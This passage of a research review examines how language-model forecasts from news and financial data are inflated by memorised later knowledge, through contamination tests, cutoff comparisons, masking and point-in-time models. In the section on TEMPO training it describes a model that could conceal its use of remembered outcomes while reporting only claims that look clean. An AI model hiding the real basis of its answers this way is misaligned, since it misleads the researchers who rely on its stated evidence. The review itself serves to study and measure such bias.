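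The experiment closest to news used dated events from Wikipedia's archive of current events. The researchers made multiple-choice questions from the original wording, and then had o4-mini reword the questions without changing the options or the answers:

| Model | Change after the cutoff, original wording | Change after the cutoff, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −2.7 points | −0.6 points |
| GPT-4 | −1.0 points | +2.8 points |
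| GPT-4o-mini | −7.6 points | −5.0 points |

Rewording the text weakened or removed the fall in scores after the training cutoff, although the training corpus still contained the same events. For GPT-4o-mini, most of the fall remained, as one would expect if the model had learned the facts as well as the sentences.

Zhang and colleagues used OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public, to confirm that contaminated questions can look clean. They chose 40 papers from the corpus and ranked 10,000 documents using influence functions, which estimate how much each training document contributed to a particular answer. The source paper ranked first in 77.5% of cases for the fill-in-the-blank questions and 17.5% for the problems written by a model.

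This has two possible explanations. Either the model uses its memory of the paper in a way that the method does not trace, or the paper hardly helps with a multi-step problem, in which case the score is sound even though the source is in the corpus. The second explanation seems likely for mathematics, because a model that knows a theorem must still work through its consequences. It is less reassuring for news, because the answer to a question about an event is often a single fact that the model can recall however the question is worded.

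### Falls without memory

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, approached the problem from the other side and looked for falls where memory was impossible. They collected 1,646 yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with answers that became known between July 2024 and July 2026. These are not news articles, but the press reports many of the outcomes, so they could leak into a model in the same way. For each question the researchers also had the crowd's forecast from before the answer was known, and they scored the models by their improvement on it:

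score = (crowd's forecast − outcome)² − (model's forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the crowd gives an event a 60% chance, the model gives it 67%, and the event happens, the model scores 0.16 − 0.11, or about 0.05.

Zhang and Stadie then tested five models only on questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after each model's documented cutoff, and split each model's questions at the middle date. Although no answer could have been in the training data, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 all scored higher on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. An auditor who mistook the middle date for a training cutoff would have wrongly concluded that all four had memorised answers.

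Zhang and Stadie attribute the gap to recency, because a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff than about the world a year later. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest run of questions, and its gap was only 0.017. When the researchers tested all five models on the same short period, March to July 2026, the gaps shrank to 0.017 or less. The margins of error there are still around 0.05, but the pattern fits the recency explanation. The argument also assumes that the developers' documented cutoffs are right.

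### Recency, leakage and skill in one number

Zhang and Stadie's proof starts from the loss, the average squared error of a model's forecasts, for which lower is better:

observed loss = honest loss − leakage

The honest loss is the loss a model would have incurred using only what it could legitimately know. Leakage is the honest loss minus the actual loss, and it is zero after the cutoff and zero or more before it. Suppose a model's loss is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. If its honest loss before the cutoff was also 0.15, nothing leaked and recency explains the whole gap. If it was 0.20, the whole gap is leakage. If the earlier questions were harder, so that the honest loss was 0.25, the leakage is 0.10, twice the gap. All three cases produce the same forecasts and scores, so more questions would not distinguish them, as in Lopez-Lira and colleagues' theorem.

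Equal scores before and after the cutoff do not rule out memorisation. A model may owe half its success on older questions to memory and still score the same on newer ones, if the older questions were enough harder to offset the advantage.

In the example, the theorem allows any leakage from 0 to 0.85. Most of that range is implausible. At the upper limit, the model would have been certain of the wrong answer every time without leakage. A forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.25. If the model would have done no worse than that without leakage, leakage cannot exceed 0.10. That range is still too wide to be of much use, because the true loss could be anything from equal to the observed loss to two-thirds higher.

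Zhang and Stadie also worked out which questions leakage distorts most. In their model, a leaking forecast lies somewhere between the honest forecast and the actual outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here w runs from 0 for no memory to 1 for a fully remembered answer. The leakage on a question is the honest loss multiplied by w(2 − w). Suppose that without memory a model would have given a 60% chance that Halvick's shares would fall, an honest loss of 0.16. With w = 0.5, its forecast rises to 80% and its loss drops by three-quarters, to 0.04. Vague recollection can therefore distort a score almost as much as exact recall, and the distortion is largest where the outcome was surprising and the press covered it well.

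### A matched clean control

To separate leakage from recency, a researcher needs information beyond the model's scores, such as a known cutoff date. Background knowledge should fade gradually while memory of outcomes stops abruptly, so a sudden jump in the loss at the cutoff measures the leakage just before it. The jump can be hidden because some events are practically decided before the cutoff but become official afterwards, and because the web has had little time to cover outcomes from the last weeks before it. Many cutoff dates are also uncertain.

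The other source is a second model that cannot have memorised any of the test outcomes, because its training ended before the first of them. Zhang and Stadie call this a clean control. Both models answer the same questions, and the calculation is:

leakage = fall in the tested model's score − fall in the control's score

If the tested model's score falls by 0.06 and the control's by 0.04, the leakage is 0.02. The control may be less capable, because a constant difference in ability cancels out. But for the comparison to work, the two models' scores would have to change over time in the same way if there were no leakage. If the control is too weak to benefit from recent background knowledge, its score hardly falls, so the subtraction removes too little and the researcher mistakes the effect of that knowledge for leakage.

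Zhang and Stadie also asked the same question in several wordings and looked for a statistical trace of leaked information in the answers. The method can detect leakage but not measure it, and it failed a stability check on real models.

### Twin models with planted answers

The researchers tested these methods on a case with a known answer. They further trained two copies of Qwen3.5-35B, an open model, on the same 95 million tokens, except that news-style documents about 988 of the forecasting questions included the outcomes for one copy and omitted them for the other. Both copies therefore gained the same background, but only one could have memorised the outcomes. The researchers randomly varied the number of documents per question among 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64.

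The effect of memory on the score rose with the number of documents. It was zero for questions with no documents, about 0.01 for one document, about 0.04 for sixteen and 0.063 for sixty-four. The effect was also 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth. The formula for leakage predicts a larger effect on harder questions, but it overstated the effect on the hardest ones.

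Comparing scores before and after the twins' artificial cutoff of April 2026 gives a gap of 0.053 for the contaminated twin and 0.001 for the clean one. The jump within 90 days of the cutoff was 0.052 for the contaminated twin and 0.012 for the clean one. The comparison therefore detected the planted leakage, and it did not raise a false alarm for the clean twin as it had for the commercial models.

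However, the jump overstated the true inflation, which averaged only 0.024 per question, less than half the jump. Of the planted outcomes, 83% were "no", so the contaminated twin had learned to lean towards "no" on every question. This barely hurt its scores before the cutoff, where most answers were "no", but lowered them afterwards, where "yes" was more common. Contamination had therefore worsened the newer scores as well as improving the older ones. Similarly, a model that has read years of stories about falling share prices could score worse when the market rises.

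### Results on commercial and open models

Zhang and Stadie first checked the method on programming problems from 2023 to 2025, where earlier work had documented contamination. GPT-4o's success rate dropped 9 points more than that of models with later cutoffs at its October 2023 cutoff. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model showed a significant drop at any other date tested.

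On the forecasting questions, they compared scores from before and after July 2025 for five models and then subtracted the gap of GPT-5, whose training ended in September 2024:

| Model | Gap in its own scores | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | +0.060 | +0.020 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 |

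None of the corrected gaps was significantly above zero. With GPT-3.5 as the control, Qwen's corrected gap rose to 0.055, which illustrates how a weak control can subtract too little. The two significantly negative gaps, for GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2, suggest that using GPT-5 as the control subtracts too much.

These results do not show that the five models are free of leakage. The tests could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.10, so they would have missed an effect the size of the twins' average of 0.024. July 2025 probably also fell inside Qwen's training period, and the tests would not have detected leakage that was equal before and after that date. A separate test at the models' own cutoffs found no significant jump for DeepSeek-V3.1, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5, but it had similar limits on what it could detect.

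GPT-5.5 did show a jump against a better control. ForecastBench, the public archive that supplied the questions, also keeps forecasts that models submitted before the answers were known, so these cannot contain leaked outcomes. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's answers with the archived forecasts of two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage over them dropped by 0.078 (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124) at its December 2025 cutoff. The estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, and the same test gave jumps of up to 0.048 at dates with no cutoff. Leakage is still the most likely explanation for a jump this large at the cutoff date. In the twins, though, the jump was about twice the true inflation, so Zhang and Stadie treat the figure as a sign of contamination and do not subtract it from GPT-5.5's score.

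## Telling a model to ignore what it knows, and hiding names and dates

Comparing scores on either side of a cutoff requires new articles and, ideally, a good control model. Researchers who want to keep their older articles often try an easier method, either telling the model to answer as if it were the date of the article or removing names and dates so that it cannot recognise the event.

### Telling GPT-4o to stop at 2010

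Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for US economic growth in each quarter from 1990 to 2023 and told it not to use any information from after 2010. Its training data covered all these quarters. They put the instruction in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot), in the user's message, or in both. They then checked whether each answer was on the correct side of 2.5% growth, which splits past quarters roughly in half.

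| Place of the instruction | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Average error, 2011–2023 | Later quarters left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 0.05 points | 1 of 51 |
| User's message only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 0.61 points | 32 of 50 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 0.59 points | 38 of 51 |

When only the system prompt told GPT-4o to ignore what it knew about certain years, it did as well on those years as on the permitted ones. After its real training cutoff, it was correct only 40% of the time. That figure is based on six quarters at most, but the average error in those quarters was 19 times the error for the years it was told to ignore.

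The instruction had more effect in the user's message. GPT-4o declined most questions about later years, and when both messages carried the instruction, nearly all the errors in its remaining answers were overestimates. A forecaster in 2010 who expected growth to return to its earlier pace would have made the same mistake, but so would a model that knew the real figures and imitated such a forecaster. The non-identification result means that the answers are not enough to tell the two apart.

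In a test on the S&P 500, the researchers told GPT-4o before each question to use no information from after the previous day. With this instruction, its average error was 0.81%, only 0.2 percentage points higher than without it. It got the direction of the daily change right 69.6% of the time, 11 points less often than without the instruction. For dates after the model's real training cutoff, the error was 17.2%.

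### How often models break the rule

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ExAnte*, tested obedience to a cutoff on four tasks. For share prices and dates of events, they first asked each question with no cutoff and kept only those the model answered correctly, because a model cannot leak what it never learned. They defined leakage as:

leakage of an answer = claims that nobody could verify until after the cutoff / all claims in the answer

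An answer with a single claim, such as a share price, scores 0 or 1. The leakage rate for a task is the share of questions whose answers contain any leak. These are the ranges for GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Task | What counts as a leak | Given the date only | Also told to use nothing later | Asked to check its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a share price a year ahead | Within 3% of the real price | 36–87% | 6–44% | 5–26% |
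| Date an unforeseeable event 30 days ahead | The exact date | 34–97% | 5–94% | 4–22% |
| State facts about a Wikipedia topic | A fact from after the cutoff | 13–20% | 10–21% | 13–23% |
| List notable research papers | A paper from after the cutoff | 66–82% | 77–86% | 39–81% |

An explicit instruction cut GPT-4o's leakage on share prices from 87% to 7%, which may be close to the minimum. If forecasts made a year ahead without knowledge of the real price have errors with a standard deviation of 40%, about 6% of them will land within 3% of that price by luck. But the instruction also increased the average difference between GPT-4o's prices and those of human analysts from $72 to $491. The model seems to have avoided the right answer partly by giving implausible ones.

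The event questions are a harsh test because they reveal that the event happened, for example by asking for the exact date of the Costa Concordia shipwreck. The only acceptable response is to decline. The results still show that timing matters. When GPT-4o was told to use no information from after a cutoff date, it gave the event's date in 38% of cases if the cutoff was a week before the event, 9.5% if it was a month before and 3.5% if it was a year before.

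Newer models show the same weakness. *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put similar questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a cutoff one day before the event, the leakage rates were 50%, 48% and 44%. With a 30-day gap, they were 7%, 5% and 41%. The one-day rates are a problem for tests that use news, since many of them ask what will happen the next day.

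Ding and colleagues found that the instruction "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" produced less leakage than "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although the two mean the same. The instruction also worked better before the question than after it. They conclude that such prompts influence a model but give it no way to check whether it may use a particular fact.

### Later knowledge that the question does not mention

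Most leaks in news research are less direct than a recalled date. A researcher who asks for the tone of the 2007 housing article does not mention the financial crisis, so the instruction has to suppress knowledge that the researcher did not ask for.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) tested the effect of telling DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.1-405B and GPT-4o to ignore what happened after a cutoff date. On direct questions about facts that had changed since the cutoff, such as who was president, the instruction changed the model's answer in about 82.5% of cases. When the later event affected the answer but wasn't what the question asked about, the figure was about 19.2%. For example, a model told to ignore everything after 2018 should answer 2020 when asked the year of the next Tokyo Olympics. A model that answers 2021 is using its knowledge of the pandemic, which isn't in the question.

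Models trained to reason at length before answering did better on these indirect questions. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 70% to 72% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 48% to 53%, compared with 14% to 20% for GPT-4o. Asking an ordinary model to think step by step can make it do worse. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, found that this prompt cut GPT-4o's rate of correct answers on indirect questions from 50.5% to 25.1%. They suspect that the extra reasoning brings up later facts.

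The proposed remedy has the model restate its cutoff in one sentence, then recall relevant facts with their years before answering. This raised GPT-4o's rate to 66.4%. In a much easier test, Llama-3.3-70B was given a pretend cutoff earlier than a historical event and had to answer whether the event had ever occurred. It correctly answered "no" 72% of the time with a plain instruction and 89.5% of the time with the two extra steps.

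These rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. For indirect questions, the same plain instruction changed GPT-4o's answer in 14% of cases in the 2025 study and 57% in the later one. Asai and colleagues kept only questions that every model in their study answered correctly without a cutoff, which may explain part of the gap. A success rate from one of these papers therefore may not apply to a different set of news articles.

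### Checking claims and retraining models

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* dates each claim in a model's explanation, and also builds this check into a forecasting system called TimeSPEC. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with reasons. A supervising step splits the reasons into claims and removes any that nobody could have known by the cutoff. If it finds one, the model searches again and writes a new draft, which goes through the same check. A final step makes the forecast using only the question and the remaining claims.

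On 1,942 older forecasting questions, the researchers measured how much of the reasoning behind each forecast, weighted by influence, came from later information. For Qwen3.5-35B, this share was 5.2% with an instruction alone, 13.1% with unchecked date-filtered search and 1.8% with TimeSPEC. Accuracy, measured as 100% minus the average squared error, was 80.5%, 85.4% and 83.9% respectively. TimeSPEC was 1.5 points less accurate than unchecked search, and the gap was less than half a point for two other models.

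Date-filtered search produced retrieval leakage of 17% to 19% on questions settled after the models' training had ended, because websites edit old pages and many pages have unreliable dates. TimeSPEC reduced the leakage to between 3% and 4%.

Two of the same researchers then tried to train the habit into the model. The system described by Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, has the model answer each question several times and list its evidence with dates. A program counts the claims dated after the cutoff. If any answer in the group contains one, each answer earns a reward based only on its number of leaked claims, n:

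reward = e^(−0.5n)

An answer gets a reward of 1 if it has no leaked claims, 0.61 if it has one and 0.37 if it has two. The reward depends on accuracy only when no answer in the group has leaked claims. Zhang and Stadie compared the trained Qwen3.5-35B with the same model given only an instruction and with the same model using TimeSPEC. Each cell gives the score, where 1 is perfect, followed by the share of claims that leaked. The last column uses the untrained model.

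| Task | Instruction only | TimeSPEC | TEMPO | Instruction only, events after the training cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank five shares by six-month return | 0.690, 12.7% | 0.590, 1.5% | 0.630, 2.4% | 0.497, 0.2% |
| Predict an athlete's salary | 0.558, 11.9% | 0.656, 0.7% | 0.631, 1.7% | 0.549, 0.4% |
| Predict a court ruling | 0.675, 2.1% | 0.811, 0.8% | 0.741, 0.6% | 0.647, 0.0% |

Both methods cut leakage sharply, and on salaries and court rulings they also improved the score. The share rankings are harder to trust because they cover December 2019 to June 2020, when the pandemic determined which companies did well, and nobody could have known that at the start. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, about the same as the model scored on events after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie treat TEMPO's higher score of 0.630 as evidence of genuine prediction.

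A model that hid its use of memory would produce the same result. The program counts only the claims that the model writes down, and once those seem free of later knowledge, the training rewards correct answers about past events that the model may remember. Liu and colleagues warn that people could use the paper's benchmark data to train models that conceal their use of later knowledge. Testing the retrained model on events after its cutoff would show whether it relies on hidden memory, but the comparison above gives only the untrained model's score on those events.

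Ding and colleagues trained models to judge answers instead of producing them. GPT-5.4 critiqued sample answers, pointing out facts from after the cutoff and giving a verdict, and smaller Qwen2.5 models learned to write the same critiques. Leakage on the event questions fell from 77% to 0.8% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 70% to 5.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. On Wikipedia topics, the smaller model's leakage fell from 22% to 14%, and the accuracy of its claims rose from 62% to 66%.

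This is the largest fall in leakage on event questions, but also the easiest kind to achieve, because a model that learned to decline them would have 0% leakage. Ding and colleagues did not test forecasts, where a useful model has to give an answer. Their results support using such training to stop models from openly stating later facts, but do not show that later knowledge no longer affects a tone score.

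### Recognising a masked company

Entity neutering is a version of masking in which a language model replaces names, numbers, places and dates with placeholders such as "name_x". Lopez-Lira and colleagues applied it to the opening statement of an earnings call by Ethan Allen, an American furniture company. GPT-4o still identified the company and the period, the first quarter of 2018. The masked text mentioned design centres, a large contract order of new products, and a gain from a change in tax laws.

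That example is striking but unusual, at least for the date. These are GPT-4o's results for text from before its cutoff:

| Masked text | Companies | Right company | Right year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening statement of a call | Apple | 100% | 96% |
| Opening statement of a call | Largest third | 66% | 45% |
| Opening statement of a call | Smallest third | 31% | 33% |
| A month of headlines | Seven technology giants | 70% | 33% |
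| A month of headlines | Small and medium | 8% | 15% |
| A single headline | Largest tenth | 7.5% | – |
| A single headline | Smallest tenth | 0.6% | – |

GPT-4o named the exact quarter for 93% of Apple's calls, but for only 8% of calls by large companies in general and 6% of calls by small ones.

GPT-4o's 7.5% accuracy on single headlines is even less alarming than it looks, because always naming the company with the most headlines would have been right 7.0% of the time. Lopez-Lira and colleagues note that 7.5% is five times what random guessing among the largest companies would achieve.

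A model that knows what a company sells can often recognise it in news that the model has never seen. Given a month of masked headlines, GPT-4o named the right company in 21% of cases from before its cutoff and 29% of cases from after it, though the later figure comes from only 133 cases.

The researchers also tried a stronger disguise. They had GPT-4o rewrite each headline as one sentence about its likely effect on the company, then masked that sentence. "Amazon Launches Kindle in Mexico" became a statement that the firm could gain revenue from new customers in "location_x". When GPT-4o predicted a direction for the share price from these sentences, it was right 51% to 58% of the time for the seven technology giants. It still recognised Apple in 46% of cases, but Google in only 3% and Nvidia in under 1%.

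Lopez-Lira and colleagues conclude that even this disguise fails, partly because GPT-4o could identify the industry. The evidence that it could is thin. It was right for 62% of consumer companies, but for only 6% of health companies and 15% of manufacturers. Across all five industry groups it was right about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It may have answered "consumer" too often, and answering "Apple" too often could likewise explain part of the 46%.

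### When masked headlines traded better

An earlier experiment found that hiding company names could improve forecasts. Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, had GPT-3.5 judge whether headlines were good or bad news for a company's shares. They simulated buying the shares after good news and betting against them after bad news, holding each position for about a day. They then repeated this with the company's name and main products replaced by "Blahblahblah".

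The headlines came from two collections, one from the web covering 6,723 companies and one from Thomson Reuters covering 678 large companies in the S&P 500. The returns are daily averages in hundredths of a percentage point, before trading costs. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | Original | Masked | p-value of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | January 2015 – September 2021 | 25.1 | 31.0 | 0.066 |
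| Web | October 2021 – December 2022 | 16.3 | 11.1 | 0.23 |
| Thomson Reuters | January 2015 – September 2021 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 0.017 |
| Thomson Reuters | October 2021 – December 2022 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 0.064 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if masking made no difference. Only the gap for Thomson Reuters headlines from the training period has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

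If the model had been relying on memorised share prices, the original headlines should have done better in that period. Glasserman and Lin attribute the opposite result to a "distraction effect", in which general knowledge of a company interferes with the reading of a headline. Take the neutral headline "Google to announce 2019 Q3 earnings tomorrow". A model that has memorised the poor results may label it bad news, and trading on that label would make money because of look-ahead bias. A model that has learned only that Google generally did well in 2019 may label it good news, and the trade would lose money. Glasserman and Lin argue that since look-ahead bias can only help, the harm from distraction must have been larger.

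The distraction can come from knowledge of later events. Given the news that Pfizer was to buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 classified it as bad for Allergan. With Allergan's name hidden, it classified the news as good. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, but fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. GPT-3.5 may have learned of the collapse in training and judged the earlier news by it. Glasserman and Lin suspect that most of the distraction in the training period came from knowledge of later events, because the advantage of masking was no longer significant after that period.

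Their result therefore does not show that older headlines are safe to use, because the model's memory may have lowered the original scores.

The masking was also incomplete. In a headline about merger talks between two chip makers, the software hid Xilinx but left AMD, so anyone who had heard of the deal could work out the missing name. In another, it hid Microsoft and the Xbox but left the game's title, Halo Infinite. The masked scores may therefore partly reflect memory too, which makes it harder to say how large either effect was.

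Engelberg and colleagues, who proposed entity neutering in 2025, found that masked text kept a similar tone and power to predict returns, according to Lopez-Lira and colleagues. This could mean that the original forecasts owed little to memory, or that the model still recognised the companies and memory helped in both versions. The first explanation is more plausible for single headlines, since GPT-4o could hardly ever name the company. The second is a serious possibility for long transcripts, given the identification rates.

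### Where masking is defensible

These results conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different texts and different kinds of memory. A model has to identify both the company and the day to recall that Halvick's shares fell 24% on 16 October 2019, but it needs to identify only the company for its knowledge of the later takeover to affect how it interprets an article. Models can often identify the company from a masked transcript but rarely the quarter, so masking protects better against remembered prices than against knowledge of a company's later reputation.

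Lopez-Lira and colleagues set two conditions for valid masking. Later knowledge must not change the model's answer to the masked text, and the model must still do better than chance. Without the second condition, a poor score could mean either that the model lacks skill or that the masking removed information it needed. If the model can name the masked company, that is strong evidence that the first condition fails, but, as with other recall tests, being unable to name it does not prove that the condition holds.

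On this evidence, masking is most defensible for rating the tone of short, routine headlines about companies that the press rarely covers, because most of the meaning is in the wording and the model has little to recognise. The case for it is much weaker for earnings calls and long articles, and for anything longer than a single headline about a famous company.

Masking is a poor choice when the names are part of the question, as in Lu and Setiawan's fact-checking test or in forecasts about elections or national economies. Removing every name and date from an article about a presidential race either leaves the race recognisable or leaves too little information to predict the winner.

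Numbers need similar care. If the software replaces both figures in the Halvick article, the model cannot tell a cut of a third from a cut of 2%, and the size of the cut probably moved the shares. Writing "cut its forecast by about a third" keeps that information and hides the exact figures, though a sharp fall in profit can also help the model recognise the event.

A researcher who masks older articles can measure how well the masking works by asking the model to name the company and the date, and comparing its success rate with that of always guessing the most-covered company. Running the same test on articles published after the model's training cutoff shows how much of the recognition comes from general knowledge. For forecasting tasks, dates matter more than names, because a model that can date a profit warning to October 2019 may also have learned which way the market went.

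## Models whose training data are known

Masking and instructions do not remove what a model has memorised, and researchers who did not train the model can only infer how that memory affects a score. Researchers who train a model themselves can include or omit a text and measure the difference. However, few people outside the large companies can train a model close in scale to a commercial one.

### Planting test questions in the training text

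In *How much can we forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained models of 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters from scratch on educational web pages. They inserted questions from seven standard tests at random positions in the text, between 4 and 144 times each, and left 10,000 other questions out. They also removed near-duplicate questions, so that a model could not learn the answer to one question from another.

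The table shows the percentage of questions that three of the models answered correctly. Each had trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that DeepMind's Chinchilla study recommended in 2022.

| Parameters | Questions kept out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42% | 48% | 57% | 81% | 96% |
| 350 million | 45% | 56% | 70% | 89% | 96% |
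| 1.6 billion | 52% | 68% | 82% | 92% | 95% |

Larger models gained more from the same exposure. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens, four copies of a question raised the smallest model's accuracy by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

More training text reduced the advantage from repeated questions. For the smallest model, 12 copies of a question added 18 points after about 5 billion tokens, but made no detectable difference after about 37 billion. To find out why, Bordt and colleagues planted questions only in an early stretch of the training text and then continued with clean text. After another 2.5 billion tokens, the planted questions still had an advantage at every level of repetition. After 12.5 billion, the advantage had gone, even for questions with 144 copies. The advantage remained when the researchers instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens,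 so the model seems to need new text to forget.

OLMo-1B, a larger public model, forgot even faster. The researchers inserted four copies of each test question partway through its training, which raised its accuracy on four tests by 15 points on average. After 1% of the remaining training, 96% of that gain had disappeared.

Part of the explanation is weight decay, a setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. It also shrinks whatever earlier text contributed to them:

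share of an old update that remains ≈ e^(−λγT)

Here λ is the average learning rate (the size of each adjustment), γ is the weight decay setting and T is the number of steps since the update. If γ is 0.1 and λ is 0.0001, about 5% of an update remains after 300,000 steps. Bordt and colleagues estimate that by the end of OLMo-7B's training, the updates from the first 40% of its text had decayed to almost nothing. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the formula predicts.

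These results show that the effect of contamination on a test depends on how often the item appeared in the training data, how large the model is and how much other text the model was trained on afterwards. Researchers had commonly assumed that even slight contamination invalidates a test, but finding a test article in a training corpus is not enough to show that it changed the score.

News differs from these planted questions in ways that probably make it harder to forget. The decay formula treats each update separately, but Bordt and colleagues note that a model may keep information if later updates push its parameters in the same direction, as happens when new articles repeat an old fact. They also found that questions spread evenly through training had the strongest effect, stronger than those concentrated near the end. News follows much the same pattern when journalists mention a share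 collapse again in every profile of the company. The researchers also warn that random strings and other uniquely identifiable information may behave differently from test questions, and a figure such as Halvick's £31 million may be closer to a random string.

Later experiments with larger models support the finding on repetition, but not the idea that the effect of contamination usually fades. In Wei and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter models, questions chosen at random and added to the training data distorted scores far more when each appeared many times than when it appeared once. The effect also grew with repetition in Zhang and Stadie's 35-billion-parameter twin models, although these had little later training during which it could fade.

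Memorisation also depends on the text itself. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) used measurements from a model before fine-tuning to predict which passages it would memorise. In most cases the AUC was at least 0.9, meaning that the method ranked a randomly chosen memorised passage above a randomly chosen other one at least 90% of the time. Some passages were already easy for the model to predict, and others became easy after a single training step. An average over a test set can therefore hide a few items that the model memorised almost immediately.

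### Training a model only on the past

Researchers can apply the same control to whole years of text by training point-in-time models. In *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built two series, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, each with one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. They began with 7 billion tokens of text from before 2000, so little that they trained ChronoBERT on it for more than 70 passes. They then trained the 1999 models further on text from 2000, saved a copy, and repeated this for each later year.

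A test for leaks had each ChronoBERT model complete a sentence naming the president inaugurated after a given election. No model named a first-time president elected after its training data ended. This is a weak check, because the models often failed to name presidents elected before that date. The 1999 model answered "Roosevelt" for the 1992 election, which Bill Clinton won. A model that makes such mistakes could pass even if its training data included some later text.

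Wrong dates can let later text into the training data. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which describes a version of ChronoGPT that follows instructions, acknowledges that inaccurate publication dates may have introduced errors into the training data. For example, an editor might add a note about the takeover to the October 2019 Halvick article and leave the date unchanged. The date on which a crawler copied the page is safer, because a copy made in 2019 cannot mention anything that happened in 2020.

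### News forecasts without later knowledge

He and colleagues tested whether forecasts from news get worse when a point-in-time model replaces an ordinary one. They turned Dow Jones headlines into embeddings and used a regression, fitted only to earlier months, to predict the next day's share returns. They then simulated buying the tenth of shares with the best forecasts each day and betting against the tenth with the worst, from January 2008 to July 2023. For ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, they processed each year's headlines with the version from the year before.

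The results are Sharpe ratios, which divide a strategy's average return by its volatility, so a higher ratio means more profit for the risk.

| Model | Parameters | End of training data | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | December 2023 | 4.90 |
| ChronoBERT | 149 million | Year before the headline | 4.80 |
| ChronoGPT | 124 million | Year before the headline | 4.48 |
| BERT | 110 million | October 2018 | 4.18 |
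| StoriesLM | 110 million | December 1963 | 3.42 |

Although Llama 3.1's training data covered the whole test period, the model did not do significantly better than ChronoBERT (p = 0.315). He and colleagues conclude that look-ahead bias in this task is modest. StoriesLM, trained on news published no later than 1963, still kept about 70% of Llama's Sharpe ratio, so evidently much of the strategy's success requires no knowledge of modern companies.

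However, the comparison cannot measure a small leak, because a model's design can affect its ratio more than the leak does. ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT learned from similar text, but their ratios differ by 0.32, three times the gap between ChronoBERT and Llama.

Chun He compared ChronoGPT with Llama-2 in a separate study of Dow Jones headlines. The study suggests that models without later knowledge do so well because next-day returns depend mostly on the type of event, such as an analyst's downgrade, which even a small model can recognise from the headline. In the ChronoGPT model whose training data end in 1999, event types accounted for 82% of predictive power and the identity of the company for 4%. The figures for Llama-2 were 66% and 16%.

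Small models are of limited use for studying leaks. An earlier study found that ChronoGPT performed almost equally well with and without later text in its training data. Chun He argues that ChronoGPT's embeddings hold too little information about individual companies for this result to apply to larger models. In his data, Llama-2's embeddings of companies explained 29% of the variation in their price-to-book ratios (share price relative to accounting value), while ChronoGPT's explained only 11%.

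Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, made the comparison with a larger, 4-billion-parameter model, PIT-4B. They trained it on a trillion tokens of web text in date order and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. They processed each year's news from 2014 to May 2020 with the previous December's copy, then processed all of it again with the final copy. The copies share a design and a training method, so differences between them come mainly from the later text.

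Training on later text did not help the full-sample model. Portfolios from the fine-tuned point-in-time model earned about 11% a year more than the returns of its full-sample counterpart could explain. Portfolios from the full-sample model earned 4.5% a year more than the point-in-time model's returns could explain, which is only weak evidence of an advantage. Kelly and colleagues suggest that training on later text changes a model's embeddings without making them better at forecasting returns.

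Forgetting may also have contributed, because the final copy trained on the text from 2014 to 2020 before the text from 2021 to 2024. A model trained on all years mixed together might have remembered more. The size of the bias also depends on how researchers use a model, since in *DatedGPT*'s test of forecasts with PIT-4B, later text raised trading profits by about a tenth.

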